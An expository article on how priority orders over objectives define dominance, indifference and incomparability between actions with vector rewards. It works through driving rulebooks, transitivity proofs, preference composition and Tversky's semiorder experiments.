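# Dominance, indifference and incomparability between actions with vector rewards and ranked objectives

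## Reward vectors, priorities and the kinds of order

Many decisions serve several objectives. A self-driving car should avoid collisions, keep to its lane, leave room around obstacles and reach its destination, and a manoeuvre that helps with one of these can hurt another. Researchers in planning and machine learning often model such a choice by giving each action a *reward vector*, a list of rewards with one number per objective, where higher is better. One action *dominates* another if it is better overall. There is *indifference* between two actions if they are equally good, and *incomparability* if neither is better but they are not equally good. Which relation holds depends on the rewards and on the *priority order*, a ranking of the objectives by importance that may leave some pairs unranked.

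### Why keep the rewards apart

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some *state*, takes one of the available *actions*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. The *return* is the total reward over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, as a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector, so the return is a vector too. If γ is 0.9 and an agent earns (1, 0) and then (0, 2), its return is (1, 1.8).

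When rewards are single numbers, two policies that start from the same state can always be compared, because either one has the higher expected return or they tie. With vector rewards, the first policy may do better on one objective and the second on another, and the expected returns alone then don't determine which policy is better.

Some researchers doubt that vector rewards are necessary. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that replacing the vector with one reward requires choosing a formula that turns the vector into a score, then building an ordinary decision process whose returns add up to that score. They describe three situations in which one of these steps fails. In the first, a transport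 authority may have to plan before it knows the market price of pollution credits, so it does not yet know what weight to give pollution. In the second, it may never be able to put a figure on the beautiful view that a new train line would spoil. In the third, the formula is known but nonlinear, so the scores of individual rewards no longer add up to the score of the total, and the standard algorithms stop working.

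In all three situations a single score could still exist at the moment of choice, perhaps only implicitly in the chooser's mind, and Roijers and colleagues assume that it does. Priorities are a separate reason to keep the vector. Suppose the objectives are safety and progress, in that order, and that going round an obstacle earns (1, 3) while driving into it earns (0, 4). Adding the two rewards gives 4 for both actions, and any weight on safety above 1 makes going round score higher. If progress is measured in units a tenth the size, its values become 30 and 40, and the weight on safety must exceed 10. The weight therefore has to change with the units, even though the priority given to safety is the same.

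In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) note that driving agents usually learn from a weighted sum of objectives, which is hard to tune and depends heavily on context. They add that badly set weights have produced agents that put comfort or efficiency ahead of safety. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint about weights in motion planning, the computation of a vehicle's path.

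### What a priority means

One objective ranks above another when no gain on the lower objective, however large, makes up for a loss on the higher one. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) expresses the same idea by stating that only an improvement on a higher objective can compensate for doing worse on a lower one.

This idea entered the driving literature through *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), written at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order, where each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. In one of the paper's examples, a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle. It will collide if it stays in its lane and cross a double solid line if it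 swerves. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves.

Unlike a priority, a hard constraint only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, so it cannot be used to choose between actions when all of them are forbidden. Censi and colleagues use no notion of infeasibility. They suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision will still brake as hard as it can.

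Under strict priorities, a lower objective decides only when the higher ones are exactly tied. Measured or estimated quantities almost never tie exactly, so lower objectives rarely affect the choice. This is the main practical objection to strict priorities. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent that gives up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance and ends up standing still. They address this by ignoring differences smaller than a set size.

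### Relations, preorders and total orders

The designer ranks the objectives, and that ranking and the reward vectors together determine a separate ranking of the actions. Both rankings are usually incomplete, and order theory has exact terms for the ways a ranking can be incomplete.

| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary relation | For any x and y, in that order, it either holds or fails | "is a parent of", between people |
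| Reflexive | Everything bears the relation to itself | "is at least as tall as" |
| Transitive | If it holds from x to y and from y to z, it holds from x to z | "is an ancestor of" |
| Antisymmetric | It never holds in both directions between two different things | "is a subset of", between sets |
| Preorder | Reflexive and transitive | "is at least as tall and at least as old as", between people |
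| Partial order | An antisymmetric preorder | "divides", between positive whole numbers |
| Total order | A partial order in which every pair is related | "is less than or equal to", between numbers |

The preorder is the loosest of the three orders because it allows both ties between different things and pairs that are not related in either direction. Consider the relation "is at least as tall and at least as old as" between people. If Anna is taller and older than Ben, she is strictly above him. Two people of the same height and age are tied. If Carl is taller than Dora but younger, neither is related to the other. A partial order excludes ties between different things but still allows unrelated pairs, such as 4 and 6 under divisibility, since neither divides the other. A total order excludes both. A total preorder, such as "is at least as tall as", relates every pair but allows ties.

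Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues picture a preorder as a partial order on groups, where each group contains all the items that tie with one another.

Transitivity matters most for a chooser because it rules out cycles in which A is strictly better than B, B is strictly better than C, and C is strictly better than A. In such a cycle, whichever of the three the chooser took, another would be better. In a preorder, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, so C cannot be strictly better than A.

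### Unranked objectives and equally ranked objectives

A priority order is a preorder on the objectives, so two objectives can be strictly ranked, equally ranked or unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a driving example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks strictly above using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction rank equally. The safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked, meaning that neither is at least as important as the other. A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), gives another plausible tie, between the distance to the car in front and the distance to the car behind, with collision avoidance above both.

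When there are only two objectives, a rulebook orders actions the same way whether the objectives are tied or unranked relative to each other. A loss on one objective can be offset only by a gain on a strictly higher one, and here neither is higher. One action is therefore at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good on both objectives.

If two objectives are equal in rank and one of them ranks above a third, so does the other. This need not hold when the two are unranked against each other. Censi and colleagues draw a rulebook of seven rules in which rules 1 and 2 are unranked against each other, as are rules 2 and 3, yet rule 1 ranks above rule 3. Reading "unranked" as "equal" would imply that rules 1 and 3 tie, which contradicts the rulebook.

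Equally ranked rules and unranked rules also leave a designer with different choices. Censi and colleagues allow a designer to merge equally ranked rules into one, for instance by a weighted sum with positive weights. For a lane change near an intersection, they added a penalty for changing lanes late to a constant times a penalty for turning, and the choice of constant changed the path that the planner picked. If two rules are unranked relative to each other, the designer must first decide how to rank them. A later version of the rulebook may put either rule above the other, or declare them equal, without contradicting the original. If the original already declares them equal, a refinement as Censi and colleagues define it has to keep them equal.

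Censi and colleagues defend leaving pairs unranked with the maxim that "good specifications specify little". Ranking every pair would also be a large task. Their production system had about 15 rules, but they estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, and 200 rules make 19,900 pairs. They put human safety at the top but regarded the other priorities among the groups as open to discussion, and they wanted public debate to settle the ones that concern safety and liability. Before planning, nuTonomy's developers still resolved the remaining ambiguities until they had a total order.

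### From rulebooks to learning agents

The 2019 rulebook paper ranked outcomes by how much they violate each rule, so lower numbers were better. In 2025 Patrick Halder and Matthias Althoff built a planner on such priorities in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Preordered Objectives*. Halder and colleagues later wrote that this work connected rulebooks to an older branch of optimisation that combines strict rankings with objective-by-objective comparison. They added that, according to the same work, a rulebook can leave several incomparable solutions, so something else has to select among them. In March 2026 Abouelazm and colleagues applied the planner's relations to reinforcement learning. They added a preorder on the objectives to the MOMDP, switched from costs to rewards, and defined dominance, indifference and incomparability as relations between two actions in the same state. They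 word dominance slightly differently from the 2019 paper. Meanwhile, rulebook research has turned to uncertain outcomes and faster search, much of it by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper.

### An obstacle in the lane

A small case from Censi and colleagues has enough structure to test every definition. A car meets an obstacle in its lane and has a handful of possible paths. Four objectives matter:

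- Safety (S) is 1 if the car gets past the obstacle without driving into it, and 0 otherwise.
- Lane keeping (L) is 1 if the car stays inside its lane boundaries.
- Clearance (C) is 1 if the car keeps a set minimum distance from the obstacle.
- Progress (P) is higher for shorter paths.

Safety ranks above lane keeping and above clearance. Lane keeping and clearance are unranked against each other, and both rank above progress.

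| Action | S | L | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass within the lane | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross the line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross the line widely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive into the obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mirror route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The original case has only the first four actions and counts violations, so the signs are reversed here. It gives only the order of the path lengths, which the progress figures from 1 to 4 preserve. The mirror route, added here, passes the obstacle on the other side and has the same reward vector as crossing the line. The case is a single choice with known outcomes, so each action's return is its reward vector.

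A designer could remove the hard part of this choice by ranking either lane keeping or clearance above the other. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings when they planned paths for their test car, a Renault Zoe, past a stationary vehicle. The planned path stayed in the lane but came closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher.

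Adding the two objectives together would also produce an answer, but the answer would depend on their weights. With equal weights, passing within the lane and crossing the line each score 1 on the merged objective, and progress then favours passing within the lane, 3 to 2. If clearance counts double, crossing the line wins 2 to 1 on the merged objective, so progress is not compared.

Each of these answers requires a judgement beyond the stated priorities. Using only those priorities, which of the five actions may a chooser rule out, and what remains open among the rest?

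## Dominance under ranked objectives

Without priorities among the objectives, a chooser can rule out only one of the five actions. One action *Pareto dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Crossing the line earns (1, 0, 1, 2) and crossing it widely earns (1, 0, 1, 1). They differ only in progress, so crossing the line dominates crossing it widely and rules it out. Driving into the obstacle is not dominated, because no other action earns as much progress.

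If the designer ranks all the objectives from first to last, the comparison becomes *lexicographic*. The name comes from dictionaries, which order two words by the first letter where they differ. Similarly, the better action is the one with the higher reward on the most important objective where the two reward vectors differ, regardless of the lower-ranked objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* gives the example of a house buyer, Alice, who ranks cost above quality and quality above neighbourhood. Two houses both fit the budget and are both of poor quality, so Alice chooses the one in the better neighbourhood.

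The lane case, with one pair of objectives left unranked, lies between these extremes.

### Rulebook dominance

Censi and colleagues gave a definition that covers the cases in between. Restated for rewards instead of violations, it has two parts:

- Action a is *at least as good as* b if every objective on which a is worse ranks below some objective on which a is better.
- Action a *dominates* b if a is at least as good as b and their reward vectors differ.

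"Below" means strictly below, and two losses may rank below two different gains.

The 2019 paper words the second part differently. There, a is strictly better than b if a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a. The two wordings are equivalent because two actions are at least as good as each other only when their vectors are identical. The proof uses the following definition. An objective is *top-ranked* in a group if no other objective in the group ranks above it, so a group can have several top-ranked members. Suppose that a and b have different vectors but each is at least as good as the other, and consider a top-ranked objective among those on which they differ. One of the two actions is worse on this objective, so it must be better on some higher-ranked objective. The vectors then differ on that higher-ranked objective too, which contradicts the assumption that the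 first objective was top-ranked.

When no objective has priority over another, no gain can make up for a loss, so dominance is Pareto dominance, and an action dominates another only if it is no worse on any objective. Under a complete ranking, the action that is better on the highest objective where the two vectors differ dominates. It can lose only on lower objectives, and its gain there makes up for all of those losses. The other action doesn't dominate because it has no gain on a higher objective to offset its loss. This is the lexicographic order, which Censi and colleagues note was already used by planners that minimise rule violations.

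Many priority orders consist of strict levels with several objectives in each. The comparison then depends on the highest level where the vectors differ, and one action dominates the other if it is Pareto-better within that level. The lane case has this form, with lane keeping and clearance sharing the middle level. The five actions make ten pairs:

| Pair | Objectives on which the first is better | Objectives on which the second is better | Result |
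|---|---|---|---|
| Pass within the lane, cross the line | L, P | C | Neither dominates |
| Pass within the lane, cross widely | L, P | C | Neither dominates |
| Pass within the lane, mirror route | L, P | C | Neither dominates |
| Pass within the lane, drive into the obstacle | S | P | Passing dominates |
| Cross the line, cross widely | P | none | Crossing the line dominates |
| Cross the line, mirror route | none | none | Neither dominates |
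| Cross the line, drive into the obstacle | S, C | L, P | Crossing the line dominates |
| Mirror route, cross widely | P | none | The mirror route dominates |
| Mirror route, drive into the obstacle | S, C | L, P | The mirror route dominates |
| Cross widely, drive into the obstacle | S, C | L, P | Crossing widely dominates |

The chooser may therefore rule out crossing widely and driving into the obstacle, which leaves passing within the lane, crossing the line and the mirror route. Pareto dominance alone gives two of the six dominance results in the table, both against crossing widely. The priorities add the other four, all against driving into the obstacle.

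Passing within the lane does not dominate crossing widely, even though it earns 3 for progress and crossing widely earns 1. It has less clearance, and neither progress nor lane keeping can make up for that, because progress ranks below clearance and lane keeping does not rank above it. The narrower crossing eliminates crossing widely because it does equally well on every objective that ranks above progress.

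### Why the relation is transitive

If a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, it is not obvious that a is at least as good as c, because the gain that makes up for a's loss against b may disappear when a is compared with c. Censi and colleagues handle this by checking successively higher-priority objectives until they find a gain that remains.

Let i be an objective on which a is worse than c. We must find an objective above i on which a is better than c. Since a and c differ on i, b must differ from at least one of them there. Suppose b differs from a on i.

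1. Find an objective i₀, either i itself or one above it, on which a is better than b. If a is better than b on i, then i₀ is i. If a is worse than b on i, the definition supplies a higher objective on which a is better.
2. Compare b with c on i₀. If b is at least as good there, then a is better than c there, and the search is over.
3. Otherwise b is worse than c on i₀. Because b is at least as good as c overall, there is an objective i₁ above i₀ on which b is better than c.
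4. Compare a with b on i₁. If a is at least as good there, a is better than c there, and the search is over. Otherwise a is worse than b on i₁, so there is an objective i₂ above i₁ on which a is better than b. Go back to step 2 with i₂ in place of i₀.

If b instead differs from c on i, the same search starts at step 4, with an objective on which b is better than c.

Each round moves to a strictly higher-ranked objective, so the search never visits the same objective twice. There are finitely many objectives, so the search must end, and it can end only at an objective on which a is better than c. That objective cannot be i, because a is worse than c on i, so it ranks above i.

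In this example, the search has to continue to a higher-ranked objective. Let objective 1 rank above objective 2 and objective 2 above objective 3, with a = (1, 1, 0), b = (1, 0, 1) and c = (0, 1, 1). Action a is worse than both b and c on objective 3. It makes up for this against b by being better on objective 2, but it only equals c there. Since b is worse than c on objective 2, b must be better than c on a higher-ranked objective, which is objective 1. Action a equals b on objective 1, so a is also better than c there.

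Finiteness is more than a convenience. Imagine an endless list of objectives, each ranking above the one before, and let

- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …),
- b = (0, 1, 0, 1, …),
- c = (2, 0, 2, 0, …).

Every loss that a has against b is outranked by a gain on a later objective, so a is at least as good as b. In the same way, b is at least as good as c. But a is never better than c and is worse on every second objective, so it is not at least as good as c. Transitivity fails here because there is no highest-ranked objective.

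With finitely many objectives, dominance is transitive too. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a is at least as good as c, and their vectors can't be identical. If a and c had identical vectors, a and b would each be at least as good as the other, so a and b would also have identical vectors, and a would not dominate b.

Transitivity guarantees that a finite, non-empty set of actions has at least one undominated action. *Preference Queries* (Chomicki, 2002) includes a similar theorem about *winnow*, an operation that keeps the rows of a database table that no other row beats. Winnow never empties a finite, non-empty table if the preference relation is transitive and nothing beats itself. For actions, if we start from any dominated action and repeatedly move to one that dominates the current action, we can't revisit an action, so we end at an undominated one. By transitivity, that action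 dominates the one we started from. A chooser can therefore delete dominated actions one by one, in any order, and always reach the same undominated set.

### Two equivalent tests

The definition asks for a suitable gain to match every loss. A shorter test looks only at the top of the list of differences:

If actions a and b have different reward vectors, a dominates b exactly when a is better on every top-ranked objective among those on which they differ.

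Suppose a dominates b, and take a top-ranked objective on which they differ. If a were worse there, it would have to be better on a higher-ranked objective, contradicting the choice of a top-ranked one. So a is better there. Conversely, suppose a is better on every top-ranked objective on which they differ, and let i be any objective on which a is worse. Then i is not top-ranked, so a and b also differ on an objective ranked above it. Moving up through the objectives on which they differ until none is higher leads to a top-ranked one above i, and a is better on it.

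The vectors for passing within the lane and crossing the line differ on lane keeping, clearance and progress. Lane keeping and clearance are the top-ranked differences, and each action is better on one of them, so neither dominates. Safety is the only top-ranked difference between crossing the line and driving into the obstacle, so the other three differences don't need checking.

Another test uses only lexicographic comparisons. A complete ranking *extends* the priorities if it keeps every strict priority and puts the remaining pairs, tied or unranked, in some order.

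**Every-ranking test.** Action a dominates b exactly when a beats b lexicographically under every complete ranking that extends the priorities.

Suppose a dominates b, and pick any such ranking. The first objective on which the vectors differ is a top-ranked difference, because any difference ranked above it would have come earlier. By the top-ranked test, a is better there, so a wins. Now suppose a does not dominate b. If their vectors are identical, a does not beat b under any ranking. If they differ, b is better on some top-ranked difference i. We can build a complete ranking that lists all the objectives above i, then i, then everything else, keeping the strict priorities within each part. The vectors agree on everything above i, so i is the first difference and b wins under this ranking.

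In the lane case only two complete rankings extend the priorities, one for each way of settling lane keeping against clearance.

| Place | Lane keeping above clearance | Clearance above lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Pass within the lane | Cross the line, mirror route |
| Next | Cross the line, mirror route | Cross widely |
| Next | Cross widely | Pass within the lane |
| Worst | Drive into the obstacle | Drive into the obstacle |

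Censi and colleagues give the same two orders for their four original paths. Both columns rank driving into the obstacle last and crossing widely below both crossing the line and the mirror route, which gives the same six dominance results. Passing within the lane is first in one column and third in the other, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any of the three crossing routes.

The every-ranking test also gives another proof that dominance is transitive. Each lexicographic order is transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c under every ranking, then a beats c under every ranking. More generally, as Chomicki notes, the intersection of transitive relations is transitive, but their union need not be.

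The top-ranked test takes far less computation. Fifteen objectives with no priorities among them have roughly 1.3 trillion complete rankings, but the top-ranked test needs only 15 reward comparisons and at most 210 checks of whether one objective ranks above another. The every-ranking test is useful to a designer because it makes clear that if a dominates b, no later decision about the unranked pairs can make b better than a. A chooser can therefore discard b before anyone makes that decision.

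### When one gain has to cover every loss

In Abouelazm and colleagues' wording, a dominates b if there is an objective on which a is better, and every objective on which b is better ranks below it. On the natural reading, "it" is the same objective throughout. This is *single-winner dominance*, in which a single gain has to rank above all the losses. Under rulebook dominance, different gains can make up for different losses.

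Single-winner dominance implies rulebook dominance, since a gain above all the losses is above each of them. The converse fails, and with it transitivity. Take a contractor with two clients, each of whom cares more about the deadline than about the price. Nothing is ranked across the clients. The objectives are

1. the first client's deadline,
2. the first client's price,
3. the second client's deadline,
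4. the second client's price,

with 1 above 2 and 3 above 4. Three schedules earn these rewards:

| Schedule | First client's deadline | First client's price | Second client's deadline | Second client's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Schedules x and y differ only for the first client, where x meets the deadline and y has the better price. The deadline ranks above the price, so x dominates y. Schedules y and z differ only for the second client, and y dominates z for the same reason. Both results hold under either definition. Compared with z, x is better on both deadlines and worse on both prices. Neither client's deadline ranks above the other client's price, so no single gain ranks above both losses, and x does not dominate z under the single-winner definition. Under the rulebook definition, x does dominate z, because each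 client's deadline ranks above that client's price.

This can't lead to a cycle, because every single-winner result is also a rulebook result and rulebook dominance has no cycles. So some action always remains undominated. But an option that nobody would choose can change which actions remain. If only x and z are available, both are undominated. If y is added, z drops out because y dominates it, even though x dominates y. The result also depends on the order in which a program deletes dominated actions. Deleting y first leaves x and z, while deleting z first leaves only x. Chomicki warns that algorithms for computing winnow need transitivity to be correct.

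One argument for single-winner dominance is that it is more cautious, since it ranks one action above another only when a single objective is enough to justify the result. This caution is hard to justify in the contractor's case, because each client is better off with x than with z by their own priorities. A more general objection is that anyone who accepts single-winner comparisons and wants transitivity has to accept all of rulebook dominance.

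To see why, suppose a dominates b in the rulebook sense. Assign each of a's losses to one gain that ranks above it. Start from b's vector and, for one gain at a time, change the rewards on that gain and its assigned losses to a's values. Each new vector is better than the previous one on a single objective and worse only on objectives below it, so it dominates the previous one in the single-winner sense. After the last gain, the vector equals a's. In the example, changing the second client's rewards first takes z to y, and the remaining changes take y to x. The definitions apply even if no available action earns the intermediate vectors.

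### When the two definitions agree

The two definitions agree for all rewards exactly when the priority order is an *interval order*, meaning that whenever i ranks above j and k ranks above l, either i ranks above l or k ranks above j. The name comes from representing each objective as an interval on a vertical line, where one objective ranks above another when its interval lies entirely higher.

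If the condition fails, the two-client pattern is present, meaning there are objectives i, j, k and l with i above j and k above l, but i not above l and k not above j. All four must be different. For instance, if i and l were the same objective, k would be above i and i above j, so k would be above j, a contradiction. Now let a be better than b on i and k, worse on j and l, and equal elsewhere. Then a dominates b in the rulebook sense, because each loss ranks below a gain, but not in the single-winner sense, because neither gain ranks above both losses.

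Suppose instead that the condition holds and a dominates b in the rulebook sense. If a has no losses, any gain will do. Otherwise, choose a gain i that ranks above the most losses. Suppose i does not rank above some loss l. Because a dominates b, some other gain k ranks above l. By the condition, for every loss j below i, either i ranks above l or k ranks above j. The first is false, so k ranks above every loss that i ranks above, and also above l. This contradicts the choice of i. So i ranks above every loss, and a dominates b in the single-winner sense too.

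Any set of strict levels satisfies the condition. If i is above j and k is above l, then whichever of i and k is on the higher level ranks above both j and l. If i and k share a level, they both rank above j and l. The definitions therefore agree in the lane case and under any complete ranking.

Adding just two objectives can break the condition. Suppose the designer of the lane case adds passenger comfort and cabin noise, with comfort above noise, safety above both, and neither ranked against the other objectives. Lane keeping is still above progress, but it is not above noise, and comfort is not above progress. If one path is better than another on lane keeping and comfort, worse on progress and noise, and equal otherwise, it dominates under only one of the two definitions. Separate chains like these are likely when a designer collects priorities from different sources, such as traffic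 law and a manufacturer's guidelines for passengers.

Van Benthem and Grossi (2011), in *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*, study the rulebook relation for properties that an option either has or lacks, and state that its strict part is the single-winner relation. The two-client example is a counterexample within their setting, since it has only zeros and ones. Their result on normal forms depends on this claim. They replace the original properties with complete descriptions, each listing which properties hold and which fail, and rank these descriptions by the single-winner condition. In the two-client case that ranking is not transitive, although their definition of a priority graph requires it to be. Ranking the descriptions by rulebook dominance repairs the construction.

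### Combining relations instead of rewards

So far each objective has given every action a number, so any two actions can be compared on that objective. Database and logic researchers have studied a harder problem, in which each objective is a preference relation that may leave some options unrelated. The combined preference may then fail to be transitive, even when the objectives are completely ranked.

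In Chomicki's *prioritised composition* of two relations, option s is preferred to t if the higher relation ranks s above t, or if the higher relation ranks neither above the other and the lower relation ranks s above t. Suppose the higher relation ranks a above b and nothing else, while the lower relation ranks b above c and nothing else. Both are transitive, because neither contains a chain of two preferences. Their composition ranks a above b and b above c, but ranks neither a nor c above the other, so it is not transitive.

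The composition can also contain a cycle, which is worse than a gap. Suppose the higher relation again contains only a preference for a over b, while the lower one contains preferences for b over c, c over a and hence b over a. The higher relation overrides the lower one on a and b, but the lower relation's other two preferences remain, so the composition ranks a over b, b over c and c over a. Each option has another ranked over it, so winnow returns nothing. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* counts this pattern among the conflicts that priorities do not resolve when the result must be transitive.

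The problem arises because the composition treats "no preference" as a tie. If b and c were tied in the higher relation, and c and a were too, then a and b would also be tied, but the higher relation prefers a to b. So either b and c or c and a must be incomparable in the higher relation, and the composition still lets the lower relation decide that pair.

Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, use a generalised lexicographic rule that distinguishes ties from unrelated pairs, because each component is a relation of the form "at least as good as". The combined relation ranks s at least as high as t if, for every component, either that component ranks s at least as high as t or some higher component ranks s strictly above t. When the components are numerical rewards, this is the relation that Censi and colleagues defined in 2019. In the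 example with a, b and c, the higher relation does not relate b and c, and no component is higher, so the combined relation leaves them unrelated. It still ranks a above b, and no chain remains that could break transitivity.

The combination of finitely many preorders is a preorder. Suppose it ranks s at least as high as t, and t at least as high as u, but some component i does not rank s at least as high as u. Then i fails for one of the two steps, from s to t or from t to u, so some component above i makes one of the steps strict. Choose such a component j with no other such component above it, and suppose it ranks s strictly above t. It must also rank t at least as high as u, because otherwise a component above j would rank t strictly above u. So j ranks s strictly above u, and since j is above i, the combination can still rank s at least as high as u despite the failure at i. The argument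 is the same if the strict step is from t to u.

Chomicki proves that the composition is transitive under the stronger assumption that the higher relation is a *weak order* and the lower one is transitive and irreflexive. A weak order sorts the options into levels, with ties allowed within each level. Suppose the higher relation ranks a above b and does not rank c above b, and the lower relation ranks b above c. Then c is on b's level or below it, so the higher relation also ranks a above c. In a weak order every pair without a preference is a tie, so the problem of unrelated pairs doesn't arise. Comparing actions by their exact reward on one objective always gives a weak order. The ordinary lexicographic order is a chain of these exact comparisons, so Chomicki's warning doesn't affect it. A tolerance breaks the assumption, because several differences that are each too small to count can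 add up to one that counts.

Chomicki suggests handling partial priorities by composing the relations along each path from the top of the priority graph to the bottom, and preferring s to t if s is preferred on at least one path. This fails in the lane case, which has one path through lane keeping and another through clearance. Passing within the lane beats crossing the line on the lane-keeping path and loses to it on the clearance path, so each is preferred to the other. Every one of the five actions then loses to some other action, so winnow returns none of them. Rulebook dominance avoids this because it requires a win under every complete ranking, not just on one path.

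Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens also prove that their rule is the only way to combine preference relations that satisfies a set of natural conditions. These resemble the conditions Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no voting method can combine individual rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking and satisfy a short list of reasonable demands. According to Chomicki, prioritised composition violates one of the three researchers' conditions, that combining transitive relations should give a transitive result. Two operators are enough to build any priority order in their framework. "But" gives one relation priority over another, and "on the other hand" combines relations with no priority between them. For the contractor, "but" puts each client's deadline above the price, and "on the other hand" combines the resulting relations for the two clients. Schedule x is better than z for both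 clients, so the combined relation ranks x above z.

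## Indifference, exact and within a tolerance

In the lane case, crossing the line and taking the mirror route both earn (1, 0, 1, 2), so the stated objectives give no reason to prefer either. *Indifference* between two actions means that each is at least as good as the other. Because "at least as good as" is transitive, whatever dominates one also dominates the other, so either can replace the other in any comparison.

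Censi and colleagues proved that, under rulebook dominance, two actions are indifferent exactly when their reward vectors are identical. This holds even when two objectives have equal rank. Actions that earn (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two such objectives are not indifferent, but they become indifferent if the designer merges the objectives by adding them.

### Why exact ties are rare

The lane case has ties because most of its rewards are zeros and ones. Censi and colleagues chose these values for simplicity and note that real measures would be continuous. Suppose clearance is the distance to the obstacle, and crossing the line leaves 1.02 metres while crossing widely leaves 1.03. This one-centimetre difference reverses the earlier result. Crossing widely now dominates crossing the line because it is better on clearance, which ranks above progress.

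With continuous rewards, the most important objective decides almost every comparison. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, illustrate the problem with a house buyer who cares most about price. A strict priority on price would require the buyer to give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars, which hardly anyone would do.

Rulebooks partly avoid the problem because every outcome that complies with a rule has a violation of zero. If a rule measures the time a car spends above the speed limit, any two trajectories that stay below the limit tie exactly. This doesn't help when all the available actions break the rule. It also doesn't help a learning agent that works with estimates, since two estimates of a small risk are rarely equal.

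La Cava, Spector and Danai (2016), in *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression*, measured the effect of requiring exact ties in an evolutionary search for formulas that fit data. The search used *lexicase selection*, which puts the data points in random order and, at each point in turn, keeps only the formulas with the smallest error. Real-valued errors almost never tie, so the method typically chose each parent formula using only one of the hundreds or thousands of data points. Across six problems, its average rank among eight methods was 6.83, and only random selection did worse. Two versions that also kept formulas with slightly larger errors had an average rank of 1.67, the best of all. Strict priorities make later objectives irrelevant in the same way, although the experiment did not test priorities because the order of the data points was random.

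### Tolerances and semiorders

The usual fix is a *tolerance*, the largest difference on an objective that counts as no difference when a chooser compares two actions. Its theory comes from the study of human preferences, where economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot distinguish options perfectly. A well-known example uses 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing in small steps from one cube to five. A person who prefers the first cup to the last may still be indifferent between every cup and the next.

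A *semiorder* describes such preferences with one number per option and a fixed tolerance t. Option x is better than y if its number is higher by more than t, and otherwise neither is better. As Manzini and Mariotti note, the strict part of every semiorder is transitive. If x exceeds y by more than t and y exceeds z by more than t, then x exceeds z by more than 2t. A tolerance on a single objective is safe because no option is better than the one with the highest number. Problems arise when a second objective decides between options that are within t of each other on the first.

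Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called the resulting rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. His example is an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that test scores are not fully reliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer chooses the more experienced one. Each step seems reasonable, but a chain of small differences in IQ can add up to a large one.

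### Tversky's experiments

To find out whether people choose this way, Tversky built five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the higher prize, but to notice the large difference between A and E and choose E.

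Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky took a participant to prefer one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and for five of them a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. One participant chose A over B in 75% of trials, B over C in 85%, C over D in 80% and D over E in 85%, but A over E in only 15%.

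Because Tversky selected the participants for this pattern, the experiment does not measure how common it is. The pattern also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 did when the steps in the prize were 10 cents instead of 25.

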